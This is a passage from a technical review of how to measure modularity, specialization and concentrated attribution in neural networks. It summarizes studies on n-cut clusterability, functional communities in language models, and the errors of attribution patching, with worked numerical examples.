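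In some MLPs trained with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, small groups of neurons also became disconnected from the rest, which brought the n-cut near zero. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. Their reason was sensible, but replacing networks because of their scores can bias the results. In a checkpoint study, researchers should instead decide beforehand how to treat disconnected groups, for example by scoring only the largest connected part of every network.

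### The same function with a different score

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$. A researcher can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds to its input) by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. This changes the network's graph without changing the function the network computes.

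Rescaling a network's weights can greatly change its n-cut. In a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons without biases, and two outputs, where all eight weights are 0.5, the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1.0. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 gives it links of strength 5 to the inputs and 0.05 to the outputs. Doing the reverse for the second neuron gives it links of strength 0.05 to the inputs and 5 to the outputs. Grouping the first neuron with the inputs and the second with the outputs then gives an n-cut of 0.02, so the network looks almost perfectly modular even though it has no modular structure.

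When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have low n-cuts, training could have lowered the score by rescaling neurons. To prevent this, they rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined length of $\sqrt{2}$, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, this gives both versions of the network incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 0.25, and the n-cut returns to 1.0. Checkpoint studies of ReLU networks need the same step before every measurement. Otherwise the n-cut could change only because incoming weights had grown faster than outgoing ones.

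Other weight changes besides rescaling can also leave a network's outputs the same. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows that if two ReLU neurons are active on exactly the same training inputs, one can mix their weights in certain ways without changing the network's outputs on those inputs. The paper argues that a representation of a network should be unaffected by such changes if it is to reveal the network's computation. Normalizing each neuron separately doesn't remove the effect of this mixing.

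### Results for image classifiers

The first version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. It divided each network's neurons into four groups and compared the network's n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies. After pruning removed 90% of the weights, 7 of 10 networks trained on handwritten digits had lower n-cuts than all their copies, as did all 10 trained on pictures of clothing. Of the 10 trained on small greyscale photographs, only 1 had a lower n-cut than all its copies, and 5 had higher n-cuts than every copy. The paper described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

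The 2021 paper replaced that version and added CNNs, including a larger type called VGG. The table shows some of its results for handwritten digits and, for VGG, colour photographs. Each cell gives the average n-cut of five networks, the average for their shuffled copies in brackets, and the number of networks that had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Dropout is a training method that randomly turns off neurons at each step.

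| Network | Regularization | Untrained | Trained, before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | None | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 (10.17), 5 of 5 | 8.88 (9.18), 5 of 5 |
| MLP | Dropout | 10.2–10.4 | 9.97 (10.30), 5 of 5 | 8.35 (9.25), 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN | None | 10.90–10.95 | 10.69 (10.67), 0 of 5 | 10.46 (10.03), 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN | L2 penalty | 10.90–10.95 | 8.05 (10.25), 5 of 5 | 10.75 (9.76), 0 of 5 |
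| VGG | None | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 (3.82), 0 of 5 | 8.13 (3.60), 0 of 5 |
| VGG | Dropout | 8.45–8.63 | 8.84 (8.28), 0 of 5 | 6.34 (7.98), 5 of 5 |

The MLP results are the most consistent. Training lowered the n-cut slightly, and pruning lowered it much more. Both pruning and dropout widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies. But even with pruning and dropout, the groups were far from being separate modules. An n-cut of 8.35 for 12 groups means that about 70% of the average group's link strength led outside it, compared with about 86% before training.

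The CNN results are less favourable. Pruning made the small CNNs less clusterable than their shuffled copies, reversing the one strong result, which came from unpruned networks trained with an L2 penalty. The averages for the unpruned VGGs are mixed, although Filan and colleagues summarized these networks as no more clusterable than untrained ones. Compared with its value before training, the n-cut was higher with dropout alone, lower with no regularization, and lower still, at 5.29, with an L1 penalty. But in the last two cases the shuffled copies had far lower n-cuts than the trained networks, so there is no good evidence of learned modules there either.

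They also tested six large networks that other researchers had trained to classify photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, though some of the differences were tiny. ResNet-50 scored 4.125 and its copies averaged 4.185, a difference that was statistically clear only because the copies' scores hardly varied. VGG-16 scored 7.80 and its copies averaged 8.21. ResNet-50's lower raw score doesn't mean that it learned a more modular solution than VGG-16, because its shuffled copies also scored much lower than VGG-16's. Most of the difference between the two networks must come from their architectures and the distributions of their weights.

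### Does the task make a network more clusterable?

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network can work independently. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version of the task, both digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were chosen separately and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The addition task should favour separate processing, because the network can read each digit without knowing the other.

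After pruning, all five MLPs trained on the addition task had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, with an average of 8.46 against 9.18. The same was true of three of the five trained on matching digits, with 8.92 against 9.04. With pictures of clothing, the gap between the networks and their copies was again larger for addition (0.41 compared with 0.35), but the networks trained on matching had the lower n-cut. The CNNs received the two images in separate input channels, and no pruned CNN had a lower n-cut than all its copies on either task.

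Another experiment went against the hypothesis. If different regions of a network specialize in different kinds of input, training on a mixture of two unrelated datasets should produce more clusterable networks than training on either alone. Filan and colleagues mixed handwritten digits with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The average n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines alone and 8.88 for digits alone.

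The memorization experiments tested whether training lowers the n-cut even when there is nothing to learn, and found that weight updates alone did not produce clusters. The researchers trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks never did better than guessing, and their n-cut stayed at its untrained level, about 10.3, even after 1,000 passes through the data. After pruning, they had the same n-cut as their shuffled copies.

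With only 3,000 random images, networks without dropout memorized every label. After pruning, each of the 10 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15 for the copies. They were about as clusterable as the networks that had learned to recognize digits. This is a serious problem for treating a falling n-cut as a sign of an emerging goal, because these networks had learned only an arbitrary list of labels. A fall in n-cut during reinforcement learning could likewise reflect memorized responses to familiar situations.

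Initial weights can affect clusterability more than the task does. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues randomly assigned hidden neurons to 10 groups before training, then strengthened the weights within groups and weakened those between them. Pruned MLPs initialized this way had an n-cut of 5.75 on digits, compared with 8.88 for those initialized normally, and were no less accurate. Networks can evidently solve the same task with very different degrees of clusterability, so a single training run is weak evidence of what the task requires.

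### Clustering by activity

Researchers can also group neurons by what they do rather than by how they connect. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) measured how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was, treated the similarities as link strengths and searched for the division with the highest $Q$. They trained 270 small MLPs on handwritten digits, with varying amounts of regularization, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They also analysed 500 untrained networks for comparison.

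They used two families of similarity measures. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, for example by whether their activations rise and fall together. Downstream measures compare what neurons do to the output. One of these is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{K} \left| \sum_{x} \sum_{o} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j} \right|,$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations of two neurons, $y_o$ is one of the network's outputs, and the sum runs over all outputs and $K$ inputs. It is large when small changes to either neuron push the outputs in consistently related directions.

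The two families of measures, upstream and downstream, can group the same neurons differently. Suppose one neuron in a driving agent responds to red lights, another responds to sirens, and both make the agent brake. Upstream measures would tend to separate them because lights and sirens come at different times, while downstream measures would tend to group them because they have the same effect. Throughout their networks, Lange and colleagues found that measures within each family mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together, but the two families gave very different groups. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the agreement among upstream measures emerged with training.

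Downstream groups seem more relevant to studies of goals, because a goal should show up in what the network does. But a researcher who finds such a group needs to check that it did not exist before training.

Lange and colleagues found that dropout raised $Q$ more than any other kind of regularization, although they had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, and they attribute the increase to neurons within each group becoming near-copies of one another, presumably so that others could take over when dropout silenced one. This redundancy may also explain why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, clusterability can rise while localization falls, because a function with many backup copies is harder to remove by ablating a few neurons.

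### Why transformers need a different graph

The procedure for MLPs relies on direct weights between neurons in adjacent layers. In a transformer, almost all communication goes through the residual stream, so a head in layer 1 can affect a head in layer 9 without any weight that belongs to just the two of them. One could add the stream's dimensions to the graph as extra points, but the coordinates of the stream are largely arbitrary. If one rotates them and adjusts every weight that writes to or reads from the stream, the network can compute the same function with completely different weights. (Normalization steps between layers limit this freedom in some models.)

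In a stream with two dimensions, writer 1 might send a signal along the direction (1, 0), which only reader 1 picks up, and writer 2 might send one along (0, 1), which only reader 2 picks up. The graph then has two unconnected parts, and its n-cut is 0. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees makes both writers and both readers use both dimensions equally. All eight links then have a strength of about 0.71, so the n-cut rises to 1.0, although each reader still receives only its own writer's signal.

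Attention also complicates the measurement. Which token positions exchange information depends on the text, so no fixed set of links between positions describes the model. The weights inside a head are also partly arbitrary. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that one can change the matrix a head uses to read information and compensate by changing the matrix it uses to write. This gives each head $d_{\text{head}}^2$ free parameters, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's internal dimension. For a head with 64 dimensions, that is 4,096 numbers that can vary without affecting what the model does.

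*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project, ran into these problems with OPT, Meta's family of language models. The author judged that $Q$ does not carry over well to attention, and tried two other approaches on models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The first was to look for a bottleneck, a point where the model passes on only a small summary of its work. Attention blocks showed no clear bottleneck, and the residual connections made it impractical to analyse the whole model at once.

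The second approach compared the models' activations on four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In some layers, activations were more similar within a category than between categories, especially for the papers and the code, but the news articles had little in common. The author found no strong evidence for or against modularity. Even a clearer pattern would have been hard to interpret, because two machine-learning papers share much of their vocabulary and would produce similar activations even in a model without modules.

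### Newer attempts

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to solve the problem of arbitrary coordinates by replacing neurons with directions in activation space, chosen so that each interacts with as few directions in the next layer as possible. They used gradients to measure these interactions on real data and searched for groups with a high $Q$. The method helped them analyse a transformer trained on modular arithmetic and a small image classifier. In two language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, the interactions remained fairly dense and the directions were no easier to interpret than those from a standard method. One possible reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, which superposition would violate.

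In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) clustered one weight matrix at a time. They divided its inputs and outputs into $k$ groups each, paired the groups, and calculated the share of the squared weights that lay inside the pairs. They formed the groups from the weights or from gradients during training, reasoning that weights that change together belong to the same mechanism. Neither method produced separable modules. With two groups, about 60% of the squared weights in a CNN trained on small photographs lay inside the pairs, compared with the 50% they expected by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, also scored 60% with two groups, but 24% with four and 12% with eight, slightly below the chance levels of 25% and 12.5%.

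These results need some care because the chance level of $1/k$ assumes groups of equal size. If one pair of groups held 72% of the inputs and outputs and the other held 28%, uniform weights would score about 60%. The published algorithm also groups inputs and outputs separately and has no step for matching the two sets of groups, and poor matches would push the score towards chance. Shuffled copies of each matrix, clustered the same way, would have been a better comparison. Still, the results fit the high n-cuts that Filan and colleagues found. A network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies even when most of its connections run between groups.

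Golechha and colleagues also made networks modular by rewarding modularity during training. After two passes of further training with an added term for clusterability, Pythia-70m scored between 95% and 98% for every number of groups they tried. This shows that a transformer's weights can be modular, but not that ordinary training makes them more so.

The most promising graph for transformers avoids the stream's coordinates altogether. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored each pair of components by how well the directions that one writes line up with those that the other reads:

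$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert \, \lVert W \rVert}.$$

$W$ is the matrix the first component uses to write to the stream, $R$ is the matrix the second uses to read from it, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. In the two-dimensional example, $C$ is 1 for each writer and its own reader and 0 for the other pairs, and rotating the coordinates doesn't change these values. Dividing by the sizes also cancels out any rescaling of a neuron. For heads, Wang first multiplied the reading and writing matrices together, so the arbitrary choices inside a head cancel out too.

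If the directions were random, the average of $C^2$ would be $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the stream. In GPT-2 small, 47% of the possible connections between heads were at least two standard deviations above this baseline, so Wang kept only connections that were unusually strong compared with others of the same kind that spanned the same number of layers. That left 1,051 of 28,512 connections, and a clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into five communities. Each spanned at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so treating layers as modules would have missed them. One community of 30 heads included all five heads known to copy repeated text, and ablation confirmed that this community was important for copying.

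Wang also tracked the scores during the training of two Pythia models. Before training, the scores were at chance. Within the first thousand steps, 61% to 84% of the connections through which one head influences where another attends scored well above chance, and none scored well below it. Pairs of heads that avoided each other's directions first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their number grew until the end of training.

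Growing avoidance is what one would expect if parts of a network were becoming more separate, but many pairs of heads can avoid each other without the network dividing into groups. The scores also show which connections the weights allow, not how much the model uses them for any particular behaviour. Because these models were trained only to predict text, the trend could reflect grammar or factual recall as easily as anything resembling a goal.

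## Testing whether clusters do distinct jobs

A network can divide cleanly into clusters that all do the same job. For example, a robot's network might have two halves that each use a separate camera to work out the direction of the goal, and that connect only at the last step, where the robot averages the two directions. The n-cut would be very low, but removing either half would hardly change where the robot goes. To find out whether clusters have distinct functions, researchers need to examine what each cluster responds to and what the network can no longer do after losing that cluster.

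### Importance and coherence

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) introduced two tests for clusters in image classifiers. A cluster is important if removing it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features of the input. In an ideally modular network, every cluster should pass both tests, because each would perform one necessary sub-task that no other cluster performs.

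The researchers represented each network as a graph of neurons, linked either by weights or by correlations between their activity. They used spectral clustering to divide small networks into 16 clusters and large ones into 32. Because layers at different depths tend to represent different things, they split each cluster by layer and tested the pieces separately. They compared each piece with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer, because a piece could otherwise look important only because it was large or came from a sensitive layer.

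To measure importance, they set all the weights into and out of a group of neurons to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy. They measured coherence in several ways. One was the difference between the largest and smallest drops in accuracy across image classes, which would be large for a group that only recognized dogs. Another was to construct an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly excite all the neurons in a group, they probably detect related features.

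Hod and colleagues summarized the results with two numbers. The first, the Fisher statistic, is

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the rank of cluster $i$ among its random groups, expressed as a fraction, with values near 0 for the most important or coherent. If clusters were no different from random groups, $F$ would average 0.98. The second is an effect measure,

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2x_i}{x_i + \mu_i},$$

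where $x_i$ is the cluster's score, such as the drop in accuracy, and $\mu_i$ is the average score of its random groups. An $E$ of 1 means no difference. The table gives results for clusters based on weights across the whole network.

| Network and images | Importance, $F$ | Importance, $E$ | Gap between classes, $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
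| VGG, small colour photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In every network, unusually many clusters were important, but in three of the five, clusters were less important on average than random groups. This can happen because $F$ gives most weight to the clusters that rank highest. Suppose a network has ten clusters. Removing any one of the first four does 1.5 times as much damage as removing an average random group, and more than removing any of the 19 random groups. Removing any one of the other six does a fifth as much damage as removing an average random group, and less than removing any of the 19. The ranks are then 0.025 for the four and 0.975 for the six, which gives an $F$ of 1.49, but $E$ is only (4 × 1.2 + 6 × 0.33)/10, or 0.68. Both values are almost exactly those found for VGG.

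A checkpoint study that reported only the average importance of clusters could therefore miss a few clusters that were becoming crucial. But 19 random groups are too few to single out one cluster confidently, since one cluster in 20 would rank above all of them by chance.

The results for coherence were mixed. In most networks, a single image could excite a cluster more strongly than random groups of neurons. The largest effect, an $E$ of 1.38, came from clusters based on activity in VGG. Some of that effect is built into the method, which groups neurons whose activity is correlated, and such neurons are easier to excite together. The clusters based on weights in VGG-16 are better evidence, although their $E$ was only 1.04 to 1.08. In every network, the gap between classes was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups, so the clusters did not specialize in particular classes,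 though they may have detected shared visual features.

Of these measures, the gap between classes comes closest to testing whether clusters do distinct jobs, because a cluster can be important without having a job of its own. The equivalent in a study of goals would be to remove a cluster and compare the fall in the goal-contrast score with the damage to other abilities, such as seeing or moving. Hod and colleagues present their tests as a screen for clusters that deserve closer study, since the tests don't show what a cluster does.

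### How much separation specialization requires

Testing for distinct jobs is hard in an ordinary classifier because nobody knows in advance what the jobs should be. Béna and Goodman avoided this problem by designing the task themselves. The network in their two-digit experiment has to output one digit if the two have the same parity (both odd or both even) and the other digit if they don't. Each of its two subnetworks can therefore specialize in the digit it receives and send the other only that digit's parity.

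In the first version of the experiment, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) used subnetworks of 100 neurons and three measures of specialization:

- **Retraining.** They retrained only the final readout of one subnetwork to name a given digit, and compared its accuracy on the two digits. A readout from all 100 neurons would have been useless, because it worked very well even when the subnetwork's recurrent weights were random. They therefore made it read from a bottleneck of five neurons, which can carry the digit's identity but little else about the image.
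- **Weight masks.** They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognized one digit, then counted how many of those weights lay in each subnetwork.
- **Correlation.** They kept one digit the same, varied the other, and measured how similar the subnetwork's activity remained.

Each measure gives a subnetwork two numbers, one for its own digit and one for the other digit. The specialization score is the difference between these numbers divided by their sum, so it is 1 for complete specialization and 0 for none.

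On the retraining and correlation measures, specialization began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. By then, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the subnetworks remained in each direction. The weight masks showed some specialization at lower $Q$, but it did not increase much until $Q$ reached about 0.4. At a $Q$ of 0.35, where about 18% of the possible cross-connections remained, the network could have almost no specialization. The later, smaller version used ablation instead of weight masks and found a similar pattern.

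These networks are tiny, and the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to others. But the task was unusually favourable to specialization, so a moderate $Q$ probably isn't good evidence of specialization in a network whose task is less neatly divided. Making a network more clusterable may not make its clusters specialize either. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that enforcing clusterability reduced accuracy and did not give the modules meaningful roles. When groups of neurons had to compete for inputs instead, accuracy stayed close to normal and the groups' activity became correlated with classes of input.

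In the later experiments, Béna and Goodman also found less specialization when the two digits in the training data were often the same, since recognizing one revealed a lot about the other. By the same logic, the CoinRun agent described earlier could do well in training without separating "coin" from "right-hand end of the level", because the two always coincided. Specialization also changed while a network was processing a single input. In networks with many cross-connections, it collapsed as soon as the subnetworks began to communicate, so a measurement at one step of an agent's episode might not hold at the next.

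Older research examined why a network would separate its functions at all. Neuroscientists had long known that the human brain processes faces and other objects in different areas, and Dobs and colleagues (2022) tested whether this might have a computational reason. According to *A tale of two lexica*, a study of how neural networks represent words, they trained one network to recognize faces and another with the same architecture to recognize objects. Each did worse than the other on the task it had not been trained for. This suggests that the two tasks need different features, so a single network could benefit from separating them. But comparing two networks can't show that a single network would do so.

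### Activity can separate before weights do

A network may develop separate functions some time before its weights reflect them. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained recurrent networks of 40 neurons to remember two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. They divided the neurons into two halves beforehand and penalized the network for mutual information between the halves, which is how much the activity of one reveals about the activity of the other. During training, they calculated $Q$ both from the correlations between neurons' activity and from the weights.

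The $Q$ for activity rose rapidly in the first 300 training steps, while the $Q$ for weights rose more gradually. By the end, $Q$ averaged 0.30 for activity and 0.11 for weights. The curves come from only 10 of the 20 runs, because in the other 10 the weights never became clearly modular. In one of the excluded runs, the network satisfied the penalty without dividing the labour. One half did both jobs, and the other half produced mostly noise, which carries no information about the first half's activity.

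The order was the same in a second task, in which networks had to separate two chaotic signals added together. When the researchers also removed the L2 penalty on large weights in this task, the $Q$ for weights fell from 0.088 to 0.013, while the $Q$ for activity barely changed, from 0.375 to 0.380. Someone measuring only the weights would have found almost no modularity in these networks. Functions may therefore be separating even when the clusterability curve is flat, and if the curve rises, the separation may have started before the rise.

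It is less clear that activity separates first in ordinary training, since the penalty acted directly on activity and could be expected to change it first. Without the penalty, the memory networks did not separate at all (their $Q$ for activity was about −0.02). The journal version, *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, notes that neurons in these networks developed mixed selectivity, responding to both bits, even though the task kept the bits independent. Other networks have separated without such a penalty. Tomoda and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues in which specialized clusters emerged in a recurrent network that learned many cognitive tasks. The "functional" modularity in Tomoda and colleagues' own study is also only a pattern of correlations, since they did not ablate either half to see which bit the network could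 no longer recall.

### Functional communities in language models

Several recent studies have looked in language models for groups of units with shared functions, often called communities. The studies differ mainly in whether they tested what the groups do.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models and thousands of prompts into matching groups, so that each group of neurons was as active as possible on its own group of prompts. A heatmap showed that each group of neurons was most active on its own prompts, but the algorithm had maximized this. A fairer test used the average activity of each group to predict which of seven categories, such as maths or translation, a new prompt belonged to. With 10 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 71%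 for groups from k-means and 14% by chance. The groups carry information about the topic of a prompt, but almost any reasonable grouping seems to do so. The study did not ablate the groups, and these results do not show that the model uses them separately.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, pruned Llama-family models separately for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and noted which blocks of weights survived. They grouped blocks that served similar skills, using ChatGPT's judgments of which skills each question required, and then trained the groups further. If a group specialized in a skill, training only that group should improve the skill more than training random blocks. It changed the weights more, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training random sets of the same size, and training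 all the blocks worked best. This counts against strong specialization, although the best blocks to train need not be the ones that already perform the skill.

Removing groups is a more direct test. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used a method from brain imaging to find groups of neurons whose activity varies together. Masking certain key groups, typically less than 2% of neurons, significantly impaired the models. The groups are therefore important, but a general loss of performance does not show that each has a distinct job.

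The most thorough causal tests are in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026). They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, estimated which MLP neurons mattered most for each prediction, and grouped neurons that often mattered together. On new prompts, they measured how far ablations changed the model's probabilities for the next token, using KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. A community explained part of a prediction if it passed three tests in the same set of layers:

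1. Ablating the community changed the prediction substantially.
2. Ablating the other MLP neurons in those layers changed it little. (The researchers spared a few neurons that matter for a large share of all prompts.)
3. Ablating the community and those other neurons together changed it substantially. Otherwise, a community could pass the second test only because the layers didn't matter.

One community, made up of six neurons in six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating these neurons on random prompts ending in "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four of the spared neurons, while ablating the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave only 0.053. The community also has a distinct job, because 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests ended in "an".

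Communities of at most 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer for 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller comparison, real communities passed for 9.9% of prompts, and communities whose neurons had been shuffled within each layer passed for 2.9%. Because the shuffled communities passed about three-tenths as often, perhaps that share of the real communities' passes is weak evidence about which neurons belong together. The other 90% of prompts might depend on larger groups or on communities the method missed.

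Most of the communities have little to do with goals. When another language model classified over 5,000 of them, 42% completed common phrases, 20% suppressed particular tokens, and only 4% retrieved or computed something. Shilov and colleagues examined only MLP neurons at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a goal-directed mechanism that works by passing information between tokens. To look for such a mechanism, a researcher could keep the three tests but measure the change in a goal-contrast score instead of the change in the next token.

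The communities also differ in how much their members duplicate one another. With the other MLP neurons in the "an" community's layers ablated, removing any one member left the divergence below 0.1, but removing a particular three raised it to 2.20. In a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would reveal the name-copying community but miss the "an" community, even though both are small and necessary as groups.

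## Measuring how concentrated attribution is

Testing a network's units one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each unit on each prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore usually estimate each unit's effect from gradients. Estimated attribution can become more concentrated during training because the computation has changed or because the estimates have become less accurate.

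### Estimating the effect of a swap

Recall the robot that fetches a cup or a book, and its score $D$, the log-odds of stepping left rather than right. Let $a$ be a unit's activity when the instruction is "cup", $a'$ its activity when the instruction is "book", and $\delta = a' - a$. Activation patching swaps the activity and measures the true effect,

$$\Delta = D(a + \delta) - D(a).$$

For a small swap, the effect is roughly the slope of $D$ times the size of the swap. Attribution patching uses this first-order term of the Taylor series as its estimate:

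$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a D \cdot \delta.$$

One backward pass gives the slope for every unit, so the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Suppose unit B's activity is 2 under "cup" and −1 under "book", and the slope is 0.9. The estimated change in $D$ is then −3 × 0.9 = −2.7. If B carries the whole effect of the instruction, actually swapping its activity changes $D$ by −3.47, from 2.08 to −1.39.

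The estimate is wrong because $D$ curves between the two activities. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{higher-order terms},$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the score. They found that most of the curvature comes from the layers after the unit, so correcting for the unit's own nonlinear function made the estimates worse. They also measured the average error for the five units with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It was 7% when Gemma-2-2B had to name a year later than a given one, and 69% when Pythia-410M had to recall facts.

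Adding the second-order term cut the 7% error to 0.6%, but reduced the 69% error only to 66%. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by attribution. If attribution's accuracy varies this much between models and tasks, it could also vary between checkpoints.

### Variants and the errors they address

Saturation is the easiest failure to see. Suppose later layers pass on a unit's activity only up to a ceiling of 1, and the activity is 3 under "cup" and 0 under "book". Replacing the "cup" activity with the "book" activity lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the slope at 3 is zero. Starting from the "book" run instead gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of 3, three times the true effect.

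Integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two activities. With five points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0), only the first is below the ceiling, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated effect has a magnitude of 0.6. With 100 points, the magnitude is 0.99.

Researchers can also score connections, or edges, as some have done to compare language models before and after reinforcement learning. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the edge from component $u$ to a later component $v$ as

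$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v L,$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two inputs and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the chosen measure $L$ with respect to the input of $v$. This estimates what would happen if only $v$ received the swapped output.

In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of swapping edges, and were about twice as large as those effects. Yet across three tasks, keeping the top-ranked edges recovered known circuits (the sets of components responsible for a behaviour) better overall than a slower method that performed real swaps. Rough estimates may be good enough to find the main components, but measuring concentration requires more accurate ones because it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

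Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined edge scores with integrated gradients by running the model on five blends of the two inputs and averaging the gradients. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as those from plain edge scores. The blends also make KL divergence usable as the metric. Plain attribution would give every edge a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum before any swap and its gradient there is zero.

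Kramár and colleagues addressed two other errors. The first occurs when an attention head attends almost entirely to one token, which saturates its attention weights. To correct it, they recalculated those weights exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the network. The second occurs when a unit's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To break up such cancellations, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the results. This helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the near-cancellations differed from prompt to prompt.

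Relevance patching changes the gradient itself. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) treated attention weights, normalization factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants during the backward pass. They also halved the gradient wherever the network multiplies two signals. If both signals equal an input of 3, the output is 9 and the slope is 6. Input times slope is then 18, twice the output, so halving the slope makes the attribution equal the output.

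For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects of swapping activations, while relevance patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

The choice of attribution method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani compared relevance patching with integrated gradients and found an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their scores for the same example. When the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits integrated gradients found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

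These problems also occur in agents. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with real swaps in two robot-control models. In one, π0.5, the correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect for changes involving direction than for any other kind of change, but the real swaps had a negative effect.

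A study can check its estimates by performing some of the swaps at every checkpoint. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example. A component's error also tended to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. They used real swaps on a few prompts to learn each component's typical error and correct for it. For factual recall, this reduced the error in each component's estimated average effect on new prompts by 75% to 79%.

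### Indices of concentration

To summarize the scores, researchers usually take their absolute values and divide each by the total, which gives unit $i$ a share $p_i$. The simplest index is the share held by the top $k$ units. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, is

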